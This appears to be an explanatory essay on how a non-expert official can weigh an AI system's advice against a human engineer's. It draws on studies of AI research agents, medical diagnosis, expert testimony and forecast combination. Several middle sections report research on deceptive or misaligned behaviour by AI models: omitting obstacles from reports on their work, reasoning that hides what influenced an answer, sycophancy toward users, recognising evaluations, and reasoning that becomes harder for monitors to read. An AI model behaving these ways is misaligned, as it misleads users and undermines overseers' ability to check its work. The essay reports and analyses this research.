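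The final diagnosis and the survey's list of papers both existed before anyone graded an AI system, but much expert work has no such answer to compare with. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model have changed in character. The agents could not look up the findings, because neither paper was public.

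The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented processors and web access. The human authors had spent months on their own papers and used far more computing power. They graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6 and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both of which mean rejection.

The agents were diligent and technically competent. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The human authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and saw that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early attempts. However, the agents' finished papers cited fewer references than the human papers, 36 against 69 in one case and 16 against 52 in the other.

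The agents' work went wrong when an idea ran into difficulty. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to no possible signals "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In a bridge report, the same fault might mean checking only three of the ways a girder can fail, finding nothing wrong and declaring the girder sound.

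The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews included many of the criticisms that the human authors later made, such as that the data were hand-picked. But the fatal criticisms were listed among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. An official could face the same difficulty with a list of 50 concerns about the bridge if the crack is listed after the handrail and before the paint.

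This evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, they saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, although this agent found more realistic data.

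Newer models may do better. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. It would be unwise to assume that the agents' poor judgement about experiments will last.

Agents do much better on tasks where a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite several evaluations in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, including making a small language model train faster. The bridge question involves both kinds of task. Engineers have accepted methods for calculating the strength of a corroded girder, and the result can be checked, but neither is true of working out everything that could go wrong with this particular bridge.

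### Reports from many professions

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on work from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. For the first version, experienced professionals compared reports by AI models with reports by other professionals and chose the better one, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. One task for investment bankers was to map the competitors in last-mile delivery, the final leg of a parcel's journey to the customer. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, but it is now several versions behind.

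Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* has current models but ranks them against one another. It uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into a score. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and the scale fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual Elo formula, a lead of 266 points means that the stronger side should win about 82% of the time:

1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)) ≈ 0.82.

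Based on the ratings, a judge should prefer Claude's work to DeepSeek's about four times in five. But the ratings don't include human professionals, so they would look the same whether Claude was far better than a human expert or slightly worse.

Even the original comparison is a limited guide to thoroughness. Professional judges know their field, so length and fluency should sway them less than the public, but a judge choosing between two finished reports may not notice a consideration that both left out. Whoever wrote the task had also already decided what to ask, which can be a large part of an expert's work.

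### What the written record leaves out

In both medical studies, the system worked from text alone, so it could not hear that a patient was short of breath or see that they were frightened, as a doctor can. In the emergency study, o1 had physical examination results only because a doctor had examined the patient and written up the findings. If that doctor had missed a swelling, neither o1 nor the two physicians reading the chart could have found it. The study is good evidence that a model can interpret a competent doctor's notes, but much weaker evidence that it could work without the doctor.

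Like the doctor who examined the patient, the bridge engineer may have information that the AI system lacks. They may have tapped the concrete with a hammer and heard the dull sound of a layer coming loose. If the inspection form has a box for the width of a crack but none for the sound, the engineer's estimate of 12 years might take the sound into account, but the AI system's estimate would not.

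Local knowledge often goes unrecorded because everyone nearby already has it. A maintenance worker may know that the drain blocks every autumn, or that lorries from the quarry cross at night despite the weight limit. An agent can't find this by searching more sources if nobody wrote it down. The engineer won't know it either, unless they talked to the maintenance worker.

Being there is not always an advantage, because a solid-looking bridge may wrongly reassure an engineer, and an official can't check an impression that exists only in someone's head. People can also give the system more information, such as photographs or sensor readings. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues expect AMIE to improve if it gets access to medical records and video. They suggest that it kept its lists of diagnoses broad because it had so little information, and that this made its plans less practical and more expensive.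 If so, some of the clinicians' advantage came from what they could see and look up rather than from better reasoning.

A clinic's record can also omit what the patient wants to discuss. Two patients had to leave the AMIE study because their conversations with the system revealed concerns other than the recorded complaint. One concern involved pregnancy and the other mental health, both of which the study excluded. These concerns came out because AMIE asks questions, though people often assume that only a human expert would discover them. A system that received only the recorded complaint would have analysed the wrong problem, however thoroughly.

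Many advisory systems answer only the question the user typed, and Kirgis and colleagues describe failing to question the premise of a request as a well-known weakness of language models. The official asked both advisers how many safe years the bridge has left. If the engineer assumed a ban on lorries and the system assumed today's traffic, the engineer's 12 years and the system's 6 could both be right. A good adviser would ask about the traffic, and might also ask what the official would do differently in each case. If a replacement takes three years to build and the official would order it now either way, the disagreement matters much less. The official can get some of this from the system by asking what it assumed and what else it would need to know.

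### Where each side leads

| Task | Who leads | Evidence and main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from a short written record | AI system | o1 scored 67% against 55% and 50% (Brodeur and colleagues); nobody on either side met the patient |
| Writing out the reasoning behind a diagnosis | AI system | Full marks on 78 of 80 answers, against 28 of 80 for attending physicians; no clear lead on dangerous diagnoses |
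| Technical tasks that a program can score | AI system, on several tests | Evaluations cited by Kirgis and colleagues; the goal was fixed in advance |
| Practical, affordable treatment plans | Experts | Blind ratings for 98 patients (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues); the clinicians had more information |
| Open-ended research | Experts | Both agent papers rejected (Kirgis and colleagues); two projects, and the reviewers knew the source |
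| Diagnosis after an interview or appointment | No fair test | No significant difference, but clinicians could examine patients and often had AMIE's notes |
| Finding the important literature | No fair test | Agents found at most 25% of the experts' papers (Zhang and colleagues); a second expert's score is needed for comparison |
| Professional reports by current models | No fair test | The leaderboard from Artificial Analysis compares models only with each other |
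| Judging a structure that one adviser has inspected and the other has not | No fair test | None of these studies covers it, and it is the official's problem |

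## What evidence should decide whom to believe?

Plato's Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone who only claims to be one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) took up a harder version of the question, in which a layperson has to choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two by people who know the field (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about people, but the bridge official can look for each kind of evidence about the AI system as well as the engineer.

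### Arguments an outsider can't follow

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if an outsider cannot find out whether it is true, and exoteric if an outsider can. For the official, "At this rate of corrosion the girder will lose a third of its strength by 2032" is esoteric, while "The last inspection found a blocked drain" is exoteric, because the official can check the file. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and an outsider will also struggle to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. So the official can rarely accept either figure, 12 years or 6, based on the argument alone.

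The official might still learn something from how the argument goes. Suppose the engineer answers every point in the system's report, but the system leaves one of the engineer's points unanswered. Goldman thinks the official can reasonably infer that the engineer knows more, even without understanding any of the points. He also thinks, with less confidence, that quick, smooth replies suggest mastery, but he warns that a well-coached witness can give them too.

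These signs are very weak evidence when the adviser is an AI system, because it can produce a rebuttal to any point within seconds, even when the point is correct. It is still worth giving each adviser the other's report, because the replies may contain a claim that the official can check without expertise. If the engineer objects that the system took its corrosion rate from a bridge beside the sea, the official can open the source and see where that bridge is.

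### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

If the official could check an argument step by step, it wouldn't matter where the argument came from. A proof can be valid even if its author guessed the theorem first. But the official is judging the adviser by the quality of the reasons given, and reasons put together after reaching a conclusion are mainly evidence of skill at constructing arguments.

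A model's written reasoning is called its chain of thought, and researchers call it faithful if it accurately reflects what influenced the answer. They often test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. When Anthropic's researchers ran such a test in April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, as reported in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

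*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included a hint. When the answer changed, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged the hint 89.9% of the time and Seed-1.6-Flash 39.7%. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

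The difference between the working and the answer matters more to the official. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. Most users read only the answer, so they usually don't find out about the hint. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the working.

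These percentages are less precise than they look. According to Young, three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about what the user believed, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava raise a deeper objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They argue that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, so omitting the hint doesn't make the steps false. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The models were small, but the point seems right, and it applies to people too. An engineer who hears that a colleague expects 6 years may look harder for corrosion, find some, and cite it. The corrosion is then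 a real reason for the estimate, but the official would still want to know about the colleague, because after talking to a more optimistic one the engineer might have found reasons for 12.

Seeing the full working doesn't always help a checker find problems. The UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations in records of simulated work by another, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full working, according to Exame. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, and other experiments have found that the working helps a checker notice problems. Still, a plausible account of an action can evidently make a checker less suspicious of it.

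An AI's written reasoning may also be getting less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI added that this finding came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and said that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

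Later work supports this. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning as developers scale them up, partly because better-trained models can solve more of a problem without writing any steps down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from the UK institute's own tests that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Design choices could add to the problem. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning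 at all.

All this research is about catching misbehaviour, and none of it involves estimates of how long a bridge will last. But it means the official shouldn't treat the working the system shows as a record of how it reached its estimate of 6 years.

Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that full transparency may be too much to demand before trusting an AI's output, because conclusions in entirely human science are uncertain too. That is fair, since the official can't see inside the engineer's head either, and people also invent reasons after the fact. But this only removes an objection to trusting the system, and the official still needs a positive reason to trust it that doesn't depend on its explanations.

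### Agreement and credentials

Agreement from other experts is weaker evidence than it appears. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them add nothing to his word. A second opinion helps only if the second adviser is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Asking the same AI system five times mostly fails this test, as does asking five engineers who all rely on the same faulty manual.

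Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. An engineer's licence means that established engineers once judged that this person understood the field's methods and basic facts. The licence is therefore only as reliable as those engineers' own knowledge. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

An AI system's nearest equivalent to a professional licence is a benchmark score, which shows how often one version of a model, with particular settings, answered a fixed set of questions correctly. A licensing exam is also just a set of questions, but it supports a broader conclusion because certain abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who can calculate the load on a girder will probably also realise that a strange result needs checking. Models' abilities can be much more uneven. The agents that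 Kirgis and colleagues tested were excellent at repairing software and poor at noticing that their experiments didn't support their conclusions. So the official should infer less about the system than about the engineer from the same exam score.

Developers also test how their models behave, for example by checking whether a model tells users about obstacles that stopped it finishing a task. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes such tests as proxies, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. The tests are also limited because models often recognise them. In an OpenAI study of six models, reported by Exame, the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions analysed.

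OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, though one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test, as people do. The models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. This suggests that test scores are more useful for choosing between systems than for predicting how often a system will go wrong. If one system hides obstacles in 2% of test tasks and another in 10%, the official has a reason to prefer the first, but shouldn't assume that its rate in real use will be 2%.

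Who ran the test also matters. AI companies publish many scores from tests they ran themselves, whereas engineers don't set their own licensing exams. An outside evaluation is better evidence if the evaluator was free to do it properly. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked the UK institute to use only OpenAI's models to process Astra's full reasoning, and the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

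### Who gains from the answer

An outsider can often discover an expert's conflicts of interest more easily than anything else about the expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that both groups studied equally good drugs and that the non-profit reports were right, so 38 drugs in 100 deserved an unfavourable report and 62 a favourable one. Company-sponsored reports would be favourable for 95 of the 100. Even if the other 5 all deserved criticism, only 62 of the 95, or 65%, would deserve their favourable reports. A reader who knew nothing about a drug would already put its chance of deserving one at 62%, so a favourable company report would add almost no information.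 An unfavourable one would be very informative. The real effect may be smaller, because companies may have sponsored research on the drugs that already looked best.

Which answer someone gains from therefore matters as much as whether they have an interest at all. An estimate of 12 years is more credible from a firm that wants the repair contract, because that firm would gain from a short estimate. The same figure is less credible from an engineer who once passed the bridge as sound and so gains from a long one.

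Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI authorities may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they operate "without social or economic pressures". An AI has no personal finances to protect, but the company that trains it has investors, customers and competitors, and it decides which answers to reward in training. Lange himself mentions market pressure to release products quickly as an obstacle to making them reliable enough. A company that sells advertising would also gain from answers that lead to purchases or keep people talking, which should worry someone asking about painkillers more than someone asking about girders. If a ministry pays for the system, the likelier problem is that the company has to please officials to keep the contract.

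Satisfying users can lead to sycophancy, or telling them what they want to hear. Young reviews one study that found that five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers users had suggested, and another that found more sycophancy in larger models. In Young's own tests, when a hint of this kind changed a model's answer, the working acknowledged the hint only 53.9% of the time. This suggests that users often won't be able to tell from the working that their own opinion influenced the answer, although the figure doesn't measure how often models give in to users, and the classification problem was worst for these hints.

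Human consultants flatter clients too, and the engineer may want the department's next contract. But the engineer signs one estimate, which stays the same whoever reads it. Two officials hoping for opposite answers about the bridge could each ask the same AI system and get a response that supports what they hoped.

Sycophancy is easier to test for in an AI than in a person. The official can give the AI the same records in several new conversations, saying in some that a senior colleague expects 6 years and in others that the colleague expects 12. If the AI's estimate shifts toward the colleague's figure, it deserves very little weight. The official can't run this test on the engineer, who will remember the first conversation.

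### What each adviser got right before

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, though there seems to be a paradox in using them, since an official who can't judge answers about bridges shouldn't be able to judge whether past answers were right. His solution is that people can sometimes check a statement later that they couldn't judge when it was made. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that it started working again after a repair. And since there are many wrong ways to repair a machine, someone who keeps choosing a right one is probably not just lucky.

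The forecasts of 12 and 6 years will take years to check, if they can ever be checked. The official could instead check shorter forecasts, such as how wide a crack will be at the next inspection. These are a fair substitute only if both kinds of forecast depend on the same skill. An adviser could be good at predicting cracks and still misjudge how much cracking a girder can survive. A record in another subject is even weaker evidence, so the system's success at diagnosing patients should hardly affect how much the official trusts its 6-year forecast.

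A short record can also mislead. An adviser who is right 60% of the time will get at least 8 out of 10 forecasts right about one time in six, so the official would need many more than ten past forecasts to tell a good adviser from a mediocre one.

An engineer answering today is more or less the same person who gave the past answers, but an AI system can change overnight when its maker replaces the model. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI documentation showing that the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An official who relied on GPT-6 Astra to mention a missing inspection file might wrongly expect the same of its successor. An AI system's track record should therefore come from the version being consulted, preferably with the same search tools and instructions.

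This would leave every new model without a record, but a model can build one quickly. The department could give the system 200 sets of old inspection records, ask what happened next to each bridge, and compare its answers with the actual outcomes. It would have to keep those outcomes out of the system's reach, because an agent that can search the web may find them, as sometimes happened in *TaxoBench*. The model may also have learned about a well-known collapse during training. The engineer could take the same test, though probably on 20 bridges instead of 200.

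*Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) accepts that people can gain knowledge from experts, but argues that using Goldman's criteria requires them to trust further sources. An official who checks a licence has to trust the licensing body, and one who reads a disclosure of interests has to trust that it is complete. This seems correct even for track records, because the official has to trust whoever recorded what happened to the 200 bridges. But recording that a bridge closed takes much less expertise than predicting it, so the official is trusting something easier to check.

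### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even if the evidence favours one adviser, the official may still have their own views about the bridge, and philosophers disagree about what should happen to those views. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's testimony should replace the reasons a person already has. According to *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), Joseph Raz's "pre-emption thesis" inspired her theory. Lange calls the version for machines AI preemptionism. It requires an AI system's output to replace a person's own reasons once that person has correctly recognised the system as an authority on the subject.

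The main argument for preemption is that an official who follows a better adviser only some of the time will be right less often than one who always does. Suppose the system is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and the official about 60%, and that their errors are unrelated. Both will be right 54% of the time, both will be wrong 4% of the time, and they will disagree 42% of the time. An official who always follows the system will be right 90% of the time. One who sides with their own opinion in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, will be right 54% + 21% = 75% of the time.

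The weak point in the argument is the phrase "no better than at random". If the maintenance worker has told the official about the unrecorded lorries at night, the official has a good reason to think this is one of the cases where the system is wrong. This is Lange's first objection. An authority may not have considered everything a layperson knows, and users may wrongly assume that an AI system has considered it because the system is so often right.

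His second objection is that preemption can trap people in a bad community of belief, because they no longer use their own reasons to question its authorities. He thinks this is worse with AI because it can shape what users see and shows no hesitation or self-doubt. Current systems do express doubt, though that doubt may not track their errors.

Third, preemption requires people to give up their own grounds for a belief, perhaps with nothing in return. Lange describes a doctor who defers to a program that gives a diagnosis without explaining which features mattered. Some image classifiers work this way, but a deep research agent supplies pages of reasons. A user may adopt those reasons as their own even when the reasons had little to do with the agent's answer.

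Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the system's output is one strong reason that users add to those they have. In practice, he says, a user should defer to a recognised AI authority by default but withhold or reconsider in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system
- there are signs of systematic bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
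- the user has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider.

One objection is that laypeople need an adviser because they are bad at weighing evidence. They may also count the same evidence twice. If the official read about the road salt in the inspection report and the system has already allowed for it, the official would be wrong to lower the estimate again. To avoid this, the official has to know what the system considered, and the system's stated reasons are an imperfect guide to that.

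Lange's practical rule partly avoids this problem, but only by giving up much of the difference between the two views. When none of the four situations applies, the user defers and their own reasons make no difference, which is close to preemption with a list of exceptions. A defender of preemption could accept most of the list, since someone who finds that a system is biased or lacks the competence to answer a question has found that it isn't an authority on that question.

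If the engineer is about as reliable as the system, their disagreement is enough to suspend deference, but the rule also gives the official no guidance on what to believe next, when it is most needed. Lange acknowledges that his account is demanding and that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities under it. Narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

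His most useful suggestion is that the official give the system the information it lacked and ask for an updated assessment. The official could do the same with the engineer. The assessment would then account for the night-time lorries without a layperson having to guess how many years to subtract for them. Given the evidence on sycophancy, though, the official should report the lorries without adding that they expect a lower figure.

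### Expert or instrument?

People trust a thermometer for different reasons than they trust a doctor. They trust a thermometer because someone has checked it against known temperatures, and they don't ask about its motives or arguments. If an AI system is an instrument, most of the criteria on Goldman's list may be the wrong ones for judging it.

In 2026 the philosopher Boisseau argued against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They reject Boisseau's objections and conclude that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

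The reply is convincing for the official, because whether the system deserves the word "expert" and whether to believe it are separate questions. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise because they lack the understanding it requires. Even if this is true, an adviser without understanding could still be right more often than one with it. Understanding might matter most on an unusual bridge, where past patterns no longer hold, but that is a prediction about reliability, which the department could test by including unusual bridges among the 200.

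Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* makes the stronger claim that a language model can't represent truth and so can't know when it is making something up. Steyvers and colleagues measured internal probabilities that separated right answers from wrong ones far better than chance, which is evidence against this claim.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without settling what AI is, in the way that scientists use a model of something they can't study directly. Testimony normally requires an intention to inform someone, which current systems probably lack. Other philosophers have responded by redefining "testimony" or "authority" so that machines can qualify, but Bell prefers to keep the usual meanings. The analogy works only where the similarities are relevant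 to the question. It works well for track records, which depend only on answers and outcomes, but less neatly for interests, which belong to the system's maker.

The comparison with a thermometer also fails, because an AI system's answer can change with the wording of the question, while a thermometer gives the same reading whatever the nurse hopes to find. The official therefore has to test the system on cases with known outcomes, as they would an instrument, and also watch for the biases they would worry about in a person.

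Another argument is that medical AI should remain a tool because doctors' authority rests on a scientific method for finding causes, whereas AI finds statistical correlations. On this view, as long as the aim of medicine is to find causes, AI can't be an authority in it and should defer to those who practise it.

This argument is good for forecasting but poor for deciding what to do about the bridge. A falling barometer is a good reason to take an umbrella even though it doesn't cause the storm. In the same way, a correlation may be enough to forecast how long the bridge will last if nothing changes, provided the bridge resembles those in the data. But bridges with frequent repairs might close sooner because engineers repair the weak ones most, and a program that relied only on that correlation might recommend fewer repairs.

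The argument also applies better to a program trained only on patient records or scans than to a language model, which has learned from textbooks that explain how salt corrodes steel. A language model can give a causal explanation, though its estimate may still come from a cruder pattern. The official can ask both advisers which part of the bridge will fail first and what would delay it. If the system's estimate of 6 years is based on the age at which similar bridges closed, it may reflect when other officials became nervous or found the money for a replacement more than when the steel would have failed.

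## How should an expert's answer and a system's answer be combined?

If the engineer and the system have both taken a test on old bridges, the official knows roughly how accurate each is and can use those figures to combine their answers instead of choosing one. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but the result depends heavily on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes, which is harder to find out.

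### A yes-or-no question

Suppose the official asks whether the bridge will stay safe for another ten years. The engineer says yes and the system says no. On the test, the system was right about 90% of such questions and the engineer about 80%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the engineer is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong, and that the official thought yes and no equally likely before asking. In 100 such questions, the official should expect this pattern:

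| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 18 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 |

The advisers disagree on 26 questions, and the system is right about 18 of them. So the chance that the system is right about this bridge is

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%.

When the advisers agree, they are right 72 times out of 74, or 97% of the time.

Odds give the same result and make it easier to add more advisers. The system's odds of being right are 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the engineer's are 0.8/0.2 = 4. If they agree, the official multiplies the odds to get 36 to 1, or 97%. If they disagree, the official divides 9 by 4 to get 2.25 to 1 in the system's favor, or 69%. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, where the system's weight is ln 9 = 2.20 and the engineer's is ln 4 = 1.39. An adviser who is right half the time has a weight of ln 1 = 0.

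The system outvotes one engineer, but if a second, equally accurate engineer independently says the bridge is safe, the two engineers have a combined weight of 2.77. The chance that they are right and the system is wrong is then 64%. The record of similar bridges can also be counted. If 80% of bridges of this age and type last another ten years, that record has the same weight as a second engineer, provided each adviser is as accurate about bridges that last as about bridges that don't.

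With only two advisers and even starting odds, the more accurate adviser's answer is always more likely to be right, so the engineer can change only how confident the official should be in the system's answer. That confidence still matters, because one mistake may be much worse than the other. If leaving an unsafe bridge open is five times as bad as closing a safe one, the official should close the bridge when the chance that it is unsafe is above one in six, or about 17%. After the system says the bridge is safe, the chance that it is unsafe is 10%, so the official should leave it open. If the engineer then says it is unsafe, the chance rises to 31%, and the official should close it even though the system is probably right.

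### Two estimates of remaining life

The advisers' estimates, 12 years and 6 years, contain more information than a yes and a no. Suppose the system's typical error (the standard deviation of its errors) on the test was 2 years and the engineer's was 3.

John Bates and Clive Granger founded the study of combining forecasts with a 1969 paper. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), they first checked both sets of forecasts for bias and corrected any they found. If the system's past estimates were a year too short on average, the official should first change its estimate from 6 years to 7.

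If neither adviser is biased and their errors are independent, each should get a weight in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its typical error. That is 1/4 for the system and 1/9 for the engineer, so the system's share is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/9) = 9/13, or 69%.

(It is a coincidence that this matches the 69% above.) The combined estimate is

(9/13 × 6) + (4/13 × 12) = 7.8 years.

The combined estimate has a typical error of 1.7 years, compared with 2 years for the system alone. Adding the less accurate adviser improves the estimate because the two sets of errors partly cancel out.

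Before using this figure, the official should ask why the estimates are so far apart. With these typical errors, two independent advisers would differ by 6 years or more only about 10% of the time. If the two advisers assumed different levels of traffic, 7.8 years would be wrong under either assumption.

### When both make the same mistakes

Errors cancel best when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, this rarely happens because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. If a crack were missing from the inspection records, for instance, both estimates would be too long.

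Bates and Granger's formula allows for this. Let σ₁ be the system's typical error, σ₂ the engineer's, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. The system's best weight is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the engineer gets 1 − w. At a correlation of 0.5, w = (9 − 3) / (4 + 9 − 6) = 6/7. The table compares the result with a plain average of the two estimates, which is always 9 years.

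| Correlation of errors | System's weight | Combined estimate | Its typical error | Typical error of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/13 | 7.8 years | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.25 | 3/4 | 7.5 years | 1.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.5 | 6/7 | 6.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 2/3 | 1 | 6.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.3 years |

The engineer's weight is zero at a correlation of 2/3, which is what we would see if the engineer made all the system's errors plus some unrelated ones. Above 2/3 the weight becomes negative, and at 0.8 the formula gives 4.6 years, which is lower than either adviser's estimate. This is logical because if the engineer exaggerates the system's errors, an estimate higher than the system's is a sign that both are too high. But a small mistake in the correlation would change the result a lot, and forecasters often don't allow negative weights.

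The correlation matters more for the risk of an early failure than for the central estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve and the official has no other information, the chance that the bridge has less than five safe years left is about 4% with independent errors and 17% with a correlation of 0.5.

The official can't measure the correlation well. If the engineer and the system have both judged 20 old bridges, and their errors on those bridges had a correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77. Bates and Granger suggested ignoring correlations when estimating weights, and *Forecast combinations* reports that later studies supported this advice. Plain averages have also been very hard to beat. In the large M4 forecasting competition, a simple equal-weight combination came third for yearly data.

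A plain average is riskier for the bridge, because there are only two advisers and one is clearly more accurate. It is more accurate than the system alone only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.25. Giving the system three-quarters of the weight, for an estimate of 7.5 years, seems a sensible compromise. If the true correlation is 0 or 0.5, the typical error is at most about a week larger than that of the best possible combination.

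### Keeping the answers separate

An engineer who has read the system's report before giving an estimate may add little to it. Suppose the engineer privately thought 12 years, read the report, and told the official 10. If the official then gives the system its 9/13 weight, the result is 7.2 years instead of 7.8, because the system's estimate of 6 has been counted twice. If the engineer had instead combined the two estimates perfectly and said 7.8, the official should accept that figure. The official can't tell which has happened without knowing the engineer's original estimate.

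The engineer may also adopt the system's mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were given wrong readings that they believed came from an AI system. The official should therefore get the engineer's estimate in writing before showing them the system's. The engineer and the system can then exchange reports, and the official can see which of them changed their estimate and why.

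The system shouldn't see the engineer's estimate first either. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four language models yes-or-no questions and told them how other people or models had answered. The stated answers were right half the time, regardless of their supposed source. When told that nine experts had all given the wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 16% when told it came from nine other language models. They would have got about 11% wrong without being told anyone else's answer. On moral questions, they followed the experts' wrong answer 64% of the time.

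Following nine experts who agree is often reasonable, and the models couldn't have known that these nine were invented. A single expert had less influence. When one expert and one other language model disagreed, the models changed their answers to only about 7% of the reading and reasoning questions, but over 90% of those changes were towards the expert's answer. All four models are smaller or older than those in the best current advisory systems, and they couldn't explain their answers. Still, it is safer to give the system the engineer's measurements without the 12-year estimate or any mention that an expert made one.

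### Why a second AI system may not help much

An official who can't afford a second engineer might ask a second AI system instead. A second system will help less than it appears to if both make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time.

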